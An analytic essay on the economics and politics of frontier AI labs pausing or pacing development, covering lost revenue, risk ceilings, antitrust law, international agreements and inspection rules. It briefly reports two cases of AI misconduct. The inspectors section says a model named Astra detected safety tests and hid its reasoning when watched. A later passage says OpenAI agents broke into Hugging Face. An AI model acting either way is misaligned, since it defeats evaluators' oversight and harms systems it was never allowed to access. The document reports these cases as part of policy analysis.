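Gan assumes that the labs use 5 percent of their computing power for safety, but this is a guess that nobody outside the labs can check. Even if the labs reported a figure honestly, it would be hard to interpret, because work that stops a model from ignoring its instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company could count all of that work as safety research.

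### What a lost month would be worth

Suppose a pause cost OpenAI a month's revenue. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that the company's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, or about $5.8 billion a month. Bloomberg reported the same month that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If a catastrophe would destroy all that value, lowering the probability of one by one percentage point is worth $14 billion to the owners. A reduction of about 0.4 points (5.8 divided by 14) would repay them for the lost month.

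A much smaller reduction in risk would justify the cost of the same month if American lives count. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, 340 million lives are worth $3,400 trillion, so one percentage point of risk is worth $34 trillion. A reduction of less than 0.0002 percentage points, or about 1 in 580,000, would therefore be worth the $5.8 billion. The owners, counting only their shares, would need a reduction about 2,400 times as large. That gap is the hazard externality in money, and it leaves out everyone outside the United States.

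This is only an illustration, because the labs' actual pauses didn't stop their revenue. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that Anthropic's latest delay doesn't affect the availability of its current models. A training pause can bring in money at first if the lab uses the freed chips to serve customers. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) mentions cynics who suspect that the labs paused to control their spending before selling shares, or because they had run out of computing power.

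A training pause costs a lab money mainly by delaying its next model. If a month's pause delays all of OpenAI's future income by a month, then at a discount rate of 3 percent a year the owners lose 0.25 percent of the company's $1.4 trillion value, or $3.5 billion. That is less than a month's revenue, and cutting extinction risk by 0.25 percentage points would make up for it.

Losing ground to rivals could cost a lab much more than the lost revenue. In Gan's model, a racing lab loses 2.75 percent of its value by waiting a month. For a company worth $1.4 trillion, that is about $38 billion, and the owners would need extinction risk to fall by 2.75 percentage points in return. The $38 billion figure is only as reliable as the speed Gan assumed, but it shows how a lab that could afford to lose a month's revenue might still refuse to lose a month's lead.

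The figure for the public, 0.0002 percentage points, counts only lost revenue and leaves out what people lose by waiting for the benefits of AI. If a month's delay in new medicines led to 10,000 more American deaths, the loss would be $100 billion, about 17 times the lost revenue, and extinction risk would have to fall by about 0.003 points to make up for it. Bostrom's timing rule gives a higher figure, 0.05 to 0.16 points for each month of delay at a starting risk of 20 percent, depending on the death rate. That is hundreds of times the figure based on revenue alone.

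## Would developers accept a rule that slowed all of them?

A lab that pauses alone may lose its lead, but a common rule would make its rivals wait too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI may soon automate AI research and advance faster than people can understand or control it. The statement says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". It asks the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

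The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, all of whom have some say in how fast their companies develop AI. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement and that the number of signatories later passed 1,300.

Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. People with very different views could therefore sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult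 and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers having a plan to panicking in a crisis. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam didn't know what form the tools for slowing down should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it helps establish "common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. That would help if each lab were willing to slow down but didn't trust the others to do the same. It would not help labs in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each lab does better by not slowing down, whatever the others do.

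### How much delay, and what would trigger it?

In his September essay, Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, but he didn't say how long a slowdown should last. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the steps he proposed. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Later, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries.

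The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes what the second step might involve. Labs could limit the computing power they use for training, restrict how they structure training runs, or limit their use of AI to improve AI. They could also agree on checkpoints. For example, once a model could break into software by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that the model was aligned before going further.

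Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists five legal requirements for frontier labs that Amodei proposed in his second essay, on 30 November. Labs would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, submit models to independent tests, admit outside evaluators, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more capable ones. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

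The wait is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. It would apply to every new frontier model, so nobody would have to prove a particular model dangerous first. Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. He supposes that once full self-improvement begins, six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, would be enough to reach the capabilities he worries about. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months, closer to what Amodei hopes to gain. The real delay would be shorter in both cases because a lab could continue its research with the previous model while it waited.

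Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different proposal on the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and labs would need sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. He and Brockman haven't said where the limits should be or how much they would delay development.

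Reece (2026) observes in *Today's AI safety posts* that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how much smarter than people it should become. A limit on capability doesn't slow a lab down until the lab reaches it, so companies could accept one, race to it and then wait there together. Similarly, Bostrom advises developers to reach the capability quickly and pause before deployment.

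### What each company has promised

Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's first essay. Altman also promised to admit evaluators, while Hassabis wrote that "the details need working through", according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. The table compares company leaders' statements with their companies' promises.

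| Company | What its leader said | What the company has promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Outside evaluators, a 14-day wait, the White House Accord |
| OpenAI | Altman: "we need to pace the frontier" | Outside evaluators, the White House Accord |
| Google | Hassabis: "the direction is correct" | The White House Accord |
| xAI | Musk: "Dario is right" | The White House Accord |
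| Meta | Zuckerberg praised the White House Accord | The White House Accord |

Anthropic's 14-day wait is the only limit on speed in the right-hand column, and the company describes it as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic also agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Evaluators can report whether a company follows its own rules, but they can't make it slow down.

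The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't limit speed either. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document with President Trump on 29 September. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and to set up an internal team to check whether the monitoring works. Each also agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess these controls and an independent board committee oversee them.

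A company could do all of this while training new models as fast as its chips allow. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. The accord makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A common rule, by contrast, is based on the idea that no company can remove the pressure to race by itself. The auditors could still be useful later, because someone would have to check compliance with a speed limit.

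Some earlier promises depended on what rivals did. OpenAI revised its safety rules in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). In June 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches said the pledge "never has to be kept" because at least one rival would always refuse. But a lab that wanted a common rule and feared slowing down alone would also make a conditional pledge, so the condition isn't evidence of bad faith.

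### Why the labs can't simply agree

American antitrust law may forbid the agreement that the labs say they need. Under the Sherman Act, courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harm to competition. But a "naked" agreement to restrict output, meaning one with no other purpose, is illegal whatever the justification. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a promise to develop AI more slowly as a naked agreement. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers, which had argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work.

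Labs that fund safety research together but set their own timetables face much less antitrust risk than labs that agree to slow down. Existing legal protections for joint research would cover only part of a pacing agreement. In a footnote to his first essay, Amodei suggested that the government could mediate or waive antitrust restrictions.

So the lack of a private agreement is only weak evidence that the labs don't want one. But antitrust law doesn't stop them from asking Congress to limit how fast they develop AI, and a limit set by law wouldn't be an agreement between competitors.

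Congress would still have to act, and Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump has rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Other politicians think a slowdown doesn't go far enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

China's government also has reason to distrust the plan. Amodei wants international coordination, but he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that it doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. China would have to accept a permanent disadvantage as part of a safety agreement, so a common rule is harder to reach between countries than between American labs.

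American labs may have room to slow down even if China doesn't. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American AI closely. Chinese labs learn from American models, copy methods that others have already tested, and sometimes obtain secrets. If American progress slows, they have less to copy and slow down too. A limit on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

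### What would inspectors have to check?

The AI Futures Project has proposed several ways to control how fast a lab develops AI, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares what inspectors would need to observe under each. The table lists the main proposals.

| Rule | Example | What inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for safety research | How the lab uses its chips |
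| Pause | No work on stronger models | That no chips train or improve models |
| Delay before new models help with AI research | Nine months | Which models researchers use |
| Ceiling on risk | 1% a month for each company | The risk itself |

Amodei's waiting period is a version of the third rule, but the AI Futures Project's example is three to four and a half times as long. Inspectors would have to know which model did each piece of research. If the law exempted safety work, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does, they would also have to decide which work qualifies.

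A ceiling on risk targets the danger most directly but is the hardest rule to check. Astra detected safety tests about half the time, according to Rodriguez. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. Assessors who can't tell whether a model is safe could hardly certify that its risk was 1 percent a month rather than 3. Chips are much easier to count, but their number doesn't measure danger.

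### Would a common rule protect the leading labs' profits?

Critics suspect that the leading labs want rules that keep newcomers out. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that labs with "armies of lawyers" would write the rules and shut out competitors. He also objects that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. The timing adds to the suspicion, since Amodei's first essay came out before Anthropic sold shares and his second 11 days after trading began.

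A limit on the speed of development could raise the leading labs' profits by sparing them the expense of racing each other. It could also protect them from new competitors if startups had to pay for the same audits and licences as the leading labs. Labs that met to discuss safety could also discuss prices, which is a good reason for a public body to set the limit.

However, Amodei's waiting period would mainly restrict the labs at the frontier. A startup would have to wait only after training its own frontier model, which already takes far more money than an audit. Labs behind the frontier could keep working normally and catch up, so the leader would have the most to lose. Requiring every developer to get an expensive licence would protect incumbents much better.

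Amodei also opposes some protections that an incumbent might be expected to seek. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance with federal rules to shield AI companies from liability, according to Mowshowitz, who agrees with him on both points. These positions would leave Anthropic exposed to lawsuits and stricter rules, though they don't prove good motives.

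A common rule could also benefit both the labs and the public. In Gan's model, the labs profit from such a rule because it makes them more likely to survive, and the same fall in risk protects everyone else. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar meeting in California, where scientists working on new DNA technologies agreed on precautions, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Provided someone else writes the rules, it is less worrying for labs to seek regulation for commercial reasons than to cut corners for them.

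### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

A regulator might promise to keep the risk below a ceiling and the delay too short for a foreign rival to overtake. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines when a regulator could keep both promises. Gan uses a monthly ceiling close to the AI Futures Project's 1 percent and allows 12 months of delay. As in his model of the race, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, so the labs have 30 months in total.

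Without any new safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so getting below the ceiling means halving the hazard almost six times. If a lab put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes. The total would be about 17 months, which fits within the 30 months. If safety research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, and no rule could meet both the ceiling and the 30-month limit. Meeting both requires safety research to be at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30).

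That minimum leaves no computing power for developing the model, so a workable plan needs more productive research. In Gan's plan, a lab works only on safety for the first months, then develops AI at the original full speed. If development would have taken half the lab's chips at the start, the same progress takes only an eighth of them 12 months later, because computing power quadruples in a year. The lab can use the rest for safety. This plan works if safety research is at least about 70 percent as productive as assumed.

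At that level, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, but they lose all of it in the first two years. A lab with no customers would struggle to pay for the growing number of chips that the plan requires. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a less demanding version needs only seven and a half months of safety work at the start, and customers lose about 4 percent over five years.

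The plan also depends on early safety research remaining useful for later models. Bostrom expects researchers to learn more once the advanced system exists, which favours a later pause. But pausing then can't undo a breach of the ceiling that has already happened.

Amodei's waiting period fixes the length of each delay, so the remaining risk depends on how much researchers learn in that time. Under a ceiling, the delay varies with how long it takes to bring the risk down to a fixed level. Companies planning a product launch would probably prefer the waiting period, because they would know in advance how long they had to wait.

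### Restraint between countries

An agreement between two countries to pause becomes harder to maintain over time, even if both keep their promise. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, the follower gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

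Now suppose both countries pause but continue to add chips. The follower could use the extra chips to catch up faster if it secretly resumed development. At the start of the pause, the leader would have 12 months to discover this and respond, but after two years it would have less than six.

The less time there is to respond, the more each country must spend on monitoring to deter the other from cheating. Eventually, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In Gan's main example, this happens when the response time falls below 6.9 months, almost 19 months into the pause. If both countries also do verified safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost makes it unworkable from the start.

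The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, which is almost twice as long as the longest of these periods. Gan's dates depend on assumed values for what each country gains, so they are only illustrative. But they suggest that countries planning a long pause should also limit the growth of computing power, since that growth shortens the response time. If the countries start out equally capable, a country that cheated would gain an advantage sooner, and deterrence would be even harder.

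Slowing only the leading country can increase the danger. In Gan's model, if the follower keeps racing, a monthly risk ceiling on the leader lowers the risk from the leader's own AI but raises the worldwide risk. A delay before new models can help with AI research, which is the kind of rule Amodei proposes, has the same effect. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff period, when AI is most dangerous and the follower can catch up. Requiring minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety spreads the delay more evenly and avoids this problem. The result depends partly on Gan's assumption that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's.

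### What accepting a rule would show

An employee can sign a statement asking for tools without giving up anything or saying how long a delay would be worth accepting. Accepting a binding rule would take time away from a lab, and the lab couldn't cite competition as a reason to refuse, because its rivals would have to wait too.

Suppose Congress offered the labs a rule that delayed all of them by 90 days. A lab with a discount rate of 3 percent a year would lose about 0.75 percent of its value. If it accepted for the sake of safety, it must expect the delay to raise its chance of surviving by at least that much. A company whose leaders talk about extinction could easily expect a gain of that size, so accepting would be little evidence of how much more delay it would tolerate. Accepting a two-year delay, in which it would lose about 6 percent of its value, would be much stronger evidence.

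A lab might also accept such a rule for reasons other than lowering extinction risk. It might hope to catch up with its rivals or to keep its lead over them. It could also support a bill that it expected to fail. Its support would be most convincing if the bill set a specific delay with real penalties and had a good chance of passing, and if the lab stood to lose an advantage over its rivals.

A refusal would be harder to interpret, because a lab might prefer slower development but distrust the regulator or fear foreign competitors that the rule didn't cover.

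## What do the labs' choices show about what they want?

No law requires frontier labs to train their next models. Their leaders know more about the danger than almost anyone and could order the work to stop, but they have mostly continued. Their behaviour suggests that they value speed more than the safety they give up for it.

The pauses of 2026 don't refute this, because a lab that resumes after a six-week pause has decided that pausing longer wasn't worth it.

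The economist Joshua Gans makes a similar inference about society as a whole: "We are not slowing down AI development because its economic value is too high." From this he argues that a superintelligence is unlikely to kill people, because it would do so only if it saw them as a threat, and people are unlikely to threaten something so valuable to them. But if each lab races only because the others do, an agreement could end the race however valuable AI is, and a superintelligence couldn't rely on people to leave it alone.

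A company's high value can't by itself explain a refusal to wait. Suppose an owner cares only about the company and discounts the future at 3 percent a year. If the company becomes worth ten times as much, a month's delay and a catastrophe both cost the owner ten times as much, so the cut in risk needed to justify the delay stays at 0.25 percentage points. The higher value makes the owner less willing to wait only if something else doesn't grow with it. For example, the leaders' own lives count for less beside a company worth $10 trillion than beside one worth $1 trillion. Or most of the value may go to whoever arrives first, in which case the lab is hurrying because of its rivals.

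### What asteroid spending shows

Gans also reports a calculation by the economist Judith Chevalier, which suggests that society values a life threatened by extinction at about $750,000, less than a tenth of the usual $10 million. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) starts with the chance of an asteroid strike. An asteroid large enough to end civilization hits the Earth about once in 700,000 years. One large enough to destroy a city hits about once in 20,000 years, with a 2 percent chance of landing on the United States. These chances add up to a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million.

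She guesses that American work on tracking and deflecting asteroids has halved this risk, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion. Over ten years, the risk falls by 12 in a million. For 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,100 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each.

The figure depends heavily on which deaths count. It is calculated as if an asteroid that destroys one city would kill every American. Excluding those smaller asteroids raises the price to about $1.2 million a life. If the large ones would kill all 8 billion people on Earth and foreigners count equally, the price falls to about $50,000.

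Gans calls the result a revealed social preference, but Chevalier more cautiously offers several possible explanations. People may consider extinction less bad than the same number of separate deaths, they may misjudge tiny probabilities, or each country may hope that another will pay. In a 2023 Pew survey she cites, 60 percent of Americans thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, and only 9 percent thought NASA shouldn't do it at all. Low spending is therefore poor evidence of low concern, even for a danger that nobody profits from increasing.

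### One refusal, four unknowns

Suppose a lab thinks that waiting a month on its own would lower the cumulative hazard by b percent. Let k be how much it counts as lost in a catastrophe, as a multiple of the company's value: 1 if it counts only the company, or 2 if its leaders value their own lives as much again. Waiting loses r percent of the company's value through discounting and L percent through the lost lead. The lab refuses to wait when

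k × b < r + L

Outsiders can see that a lab refuses to wait, but not why. The table starts with a hypothetical lab that would wait, then changes one number at a time. In the last column, three equal labs wait together, which triples b and removes L.

| | b | k | r | L | Waits alone? | Accepts a month's wait for all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
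| Doubts that delay helps | 0.02 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | No | No |
| Counts only the company | 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Is impatient | 0.2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | No | No |
| Would lose its lead | 0.2 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.5 | No | Yes |

The last four labs behave identically, but two would accept a common rule and two would reject it, so their choices don't show what they want. Gan's estimate of the contest, which he fitted to an assumed speed, doesn't show this either.

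A voluntary pause suggests that, while it lasts, a lab values waiting more than continuing, but it doesn't show how much the lab values each. Comparing the same lab before and after a shock is more useful. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its rivals were no further behind than before and its investors were presumably no more patient, so OpenAI probably paused because it now expected more safety from waiting, or because carrying on had become embarrassing.

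### What the leaders believe

Lab leaders say AI is dangerous. If they thought it was safe, their labs would race even without pressure from rivals. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, although he declined to give a single number on CNN. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and Musk calling AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization".

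A person can hold these views and still think another month would not reduce the risk. Amodei, however, believes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce it. Suppose that a two-year delay by every lab would halve the risk. If the risk starts at 25 percent, the chance of survival rises from 75 to 87.5 percent, and an owner who cared only about money should accept the delay at any discount rate below about 8 percent a year. If the risk starts at 10 percent, the chance of survival rises from 90 to 95 percent, and the discount rate would have to be below about 2.7 percent.

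Anthropic's lenders seem to want a higher return than either. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's junior debt yields about 8.5 percent a year, though part of that compensates lenders for the risk of default. So an owner who shared Amodei's beliefs could be frightened of AI and still refuse a two-year delay on financial grounds. The delay would be easier to accept if the owner counted lives as well as money.

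Other people at the labs may see much less danger. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when 1,321 AI researchers estimated the risk, the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. A lab can find plenty of capable engineers who think the risk is low.

### Reasons for going first

Amodei began his career as a biologist. He writes that he moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would be the most effective way to speed up medical research, and that he survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Someone with that history might want AI soon, no matter who builds it. Such a person would keep going even with a large lead over competitors, and would resist a long delay even if it applied to every developer. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because of AI's benefits. But he also asks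 for a law that would slow his own company, so early cures can't be his only concern.

Musk has indicated that he takes part because the race would happen without him. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that others would go ahead regardless, according to Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

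Economic models differ on how much a decision to race reveals about the racer's view of catastrophe. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), each of two countries does best to pause if catastrophic risk is above its threshold. If labs are like those countries, a lab that races must think the risk is below its threshold. In Tan's model, by contrast, a lab's decision to race reveals nothing about how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. An observer would need to know what the lab expects its rivals to do to tell which model fits.

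A lab may also race because it thinks it is the safest one to lead. Amodei founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could make the whole industry less dangerous than it would otherwise be. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats the heads of the labs as rational people who believe that whoever wins the race will decide "the fate of humanity". For such a person, b is negative because waiting lets a more dangerous rival win, so caring more about humanity makes him go faster.

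If this explanation is right, a lab would slow down once it was far ahead, share its safety methods, and accept being overtaken by an equally careful rival. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself. He adds that a lab can improve the industry's practices from second place, which Amodei concedes is partly true.

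### Money, and other people's losses

Slowing down is harder for a company with large bills. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, which makes the rival model Grok, about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available. That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic's customers mostly pay by use while many of its costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash. OpenAI depends even more on outside money. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, it reportedly expects that between 2026 and 2030 it will spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in.

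But Anthropic had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to pay the SpaceXAI bill for three and a half years, so it could probably afford a pause of several months. It also chose to sign these contracts while warning of the danger. If Anthropic had expected to slow down, it might have kept more freedom to cut its spending, although it could also use the chips to serve customers or do safety research.

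As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares. Its directors therefore have legal room to slow down for safety. However, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may pay less for the shares because of this duty.

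The hazard externality could also explain some of the haste. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a lab worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most a fifth of it. Labs would then probably guard more carefully against losses they bear themselves, such as the theft of their models, than against much larger losses to others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that labs do neglect research into unlikely disasters, and cites reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Limited liability is a weaker explanation for taking extinction risks, because the owners would die too.

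### Who stays, and what they say in public

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, left in September 2026 because he thought his company and OpenAI were racing to build systems that people might be unable to control. Axios reports that he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." When people like him leave, the remaining staff are on average more willing to race, even if nobody has changed their mind. The same selection affects who founds a lab. Amodei writes that AI's risks once made him question whether to work in the field. People who decided to stay out of the field because of those risks don't run labs, so the labs' choices are poor evidence of what AI experts in general would prefer.

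Some people with doubts still join AI labs or stay at them. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic, and Amodei says that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice they had heard about.

The leaders' warnings may also serve their companies. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Amodei's September essay repeated much of Coxon's diagnosis but committed Anthropic only to letting evaluators in, not to slowing down alone. Two months after the essay, Anthropic delayed its next model. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk endorsed the essay but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

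Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz finds that it plays down the danger and the sacrifices Anthropic would make for safety, and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Anthropic therefore seems to think that dramatic warnings would put investors off rather than help sell shares. That makes its public warnings somewhat more credible, although they could still help it recruit staff or shape regulation.

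### What would separate the explanations?

The table shows what different motives would lead a lab to do in four situations.

| Situation | A lab that races mainly because of rivals | A lab that wants advanced AI early anyway |
|---|---|---|
| It has a lead of a year or more | Slows down | Keeps going |
| Inspectors confirm that all its rivals have slowed down | Slows down too | Keeps going or seeks exemptions |
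| Someone pays for the revenue it loses by waiting | Keeps going if it would lose its lead | Waits if it wanted the money, but not if it wanted the cures |
| Its private records become public | They contain plans to slow down if rivals do | They contain no such plans |

No American lab currently seems to have a year's lead over its closest rivals. Amodei says even Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release when it had a lead of several months. This fits the idea that a lead makes restraint easier, although withholding the model didn't necessarily slow Anthropic's research.

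Inspectors haven't confirmed a slowdown by every lab either. Google kept releasing frontier models after Anthropic disclosed its training delay, and a Google manager had already spoken of "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google may want to go fast, but it must have trained those models earlier, and a six-week delay at one rival would have done little to reassure it about the others.

Nobody appears to have offered to pay a lab to wait. Anthropic's large cash reserve partly substitutes for such an offer, since it removes much of the immediate financial pressure. The company still announced a delay of only about six weeks, which suggests that a lack of cash isn't the main reason it won't wait longer.

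A leaked draft bill provides some evidence of what Anthropic sought from lawmakers in private. Politico reported in October 2026 that the company had been promoting the bill in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. This was much less restraint than Amodei publicly asked for six weeks after Politico's report, when he called for a compulsory wait for every new frontier model and said that states should be free to go further. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or may have thought a weaker bill was more likely to pass.

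OpenAI's lobbying supports the same conclusion. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says the company tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A lab that wanted proof of its rivals' restraint would normally support such audits, though it might prefer a single national rule to varying state rules.

Anthropic's prospectus also seems to conflict with Amodei's second essay. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the business depends on AI that improves itself, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Five weeks later, Amodei called full self-improvement, with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Part of the difference may be that Amodei was objecting only to full self-improvement. But a company could also consistently make both statements if it wanted the law to stop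 a race it would otherwise try to win.

### Whose preference?

The people who own, run and work for a lab may require very different safety gains before they would accept a delay. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the board, and the prospectus describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". They lose no money through a delay, so a small safety gain might persuade them. The founders have more to lose, and a company they control holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

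OpenAI's non-profit foundation controls most appointments to the board and has the final say on safety, according to 中财网's *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026). The foundation must put its charitable mission ahead of the share price, but it owns 26 percent of the company. That stake is worth $364 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a month's delay would reduce the stake's value by about $900 million, which the foundation could otherwise spend on charity.

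Investors' incentives also differ. A fund that owns shares in every leading lab loses little when one overtakes another, so it should be more willing to accept a slowdown than a founder whose fortune is in a single company. Many investors still watch for delays, and Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advises them to check whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases.

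Share prices can't show how much investors fear extinction. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would do equally badly if AI killed everyone. Supermarket shares would too, so an investor who fears extinction gains no protection by selling Anthropic shares to buy them.

A company may not have a consistent preference. Suppose three directors must choose between racing, pausing for a month and pausing for a year. The first ranks the options in that order. The second prefers a month, then a year, then racing. The third wants a year, but would rather race than pause for a month, because she thinks such a short pause would disrupt the company and achieve nothing. Two of the three prefer racing to pausing for a month, two prefer a month to a year, and two prefer a year to racing. If the board compares two options at a time and drops the loser, whoever sets the order of the votes can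 produce any of the three results.
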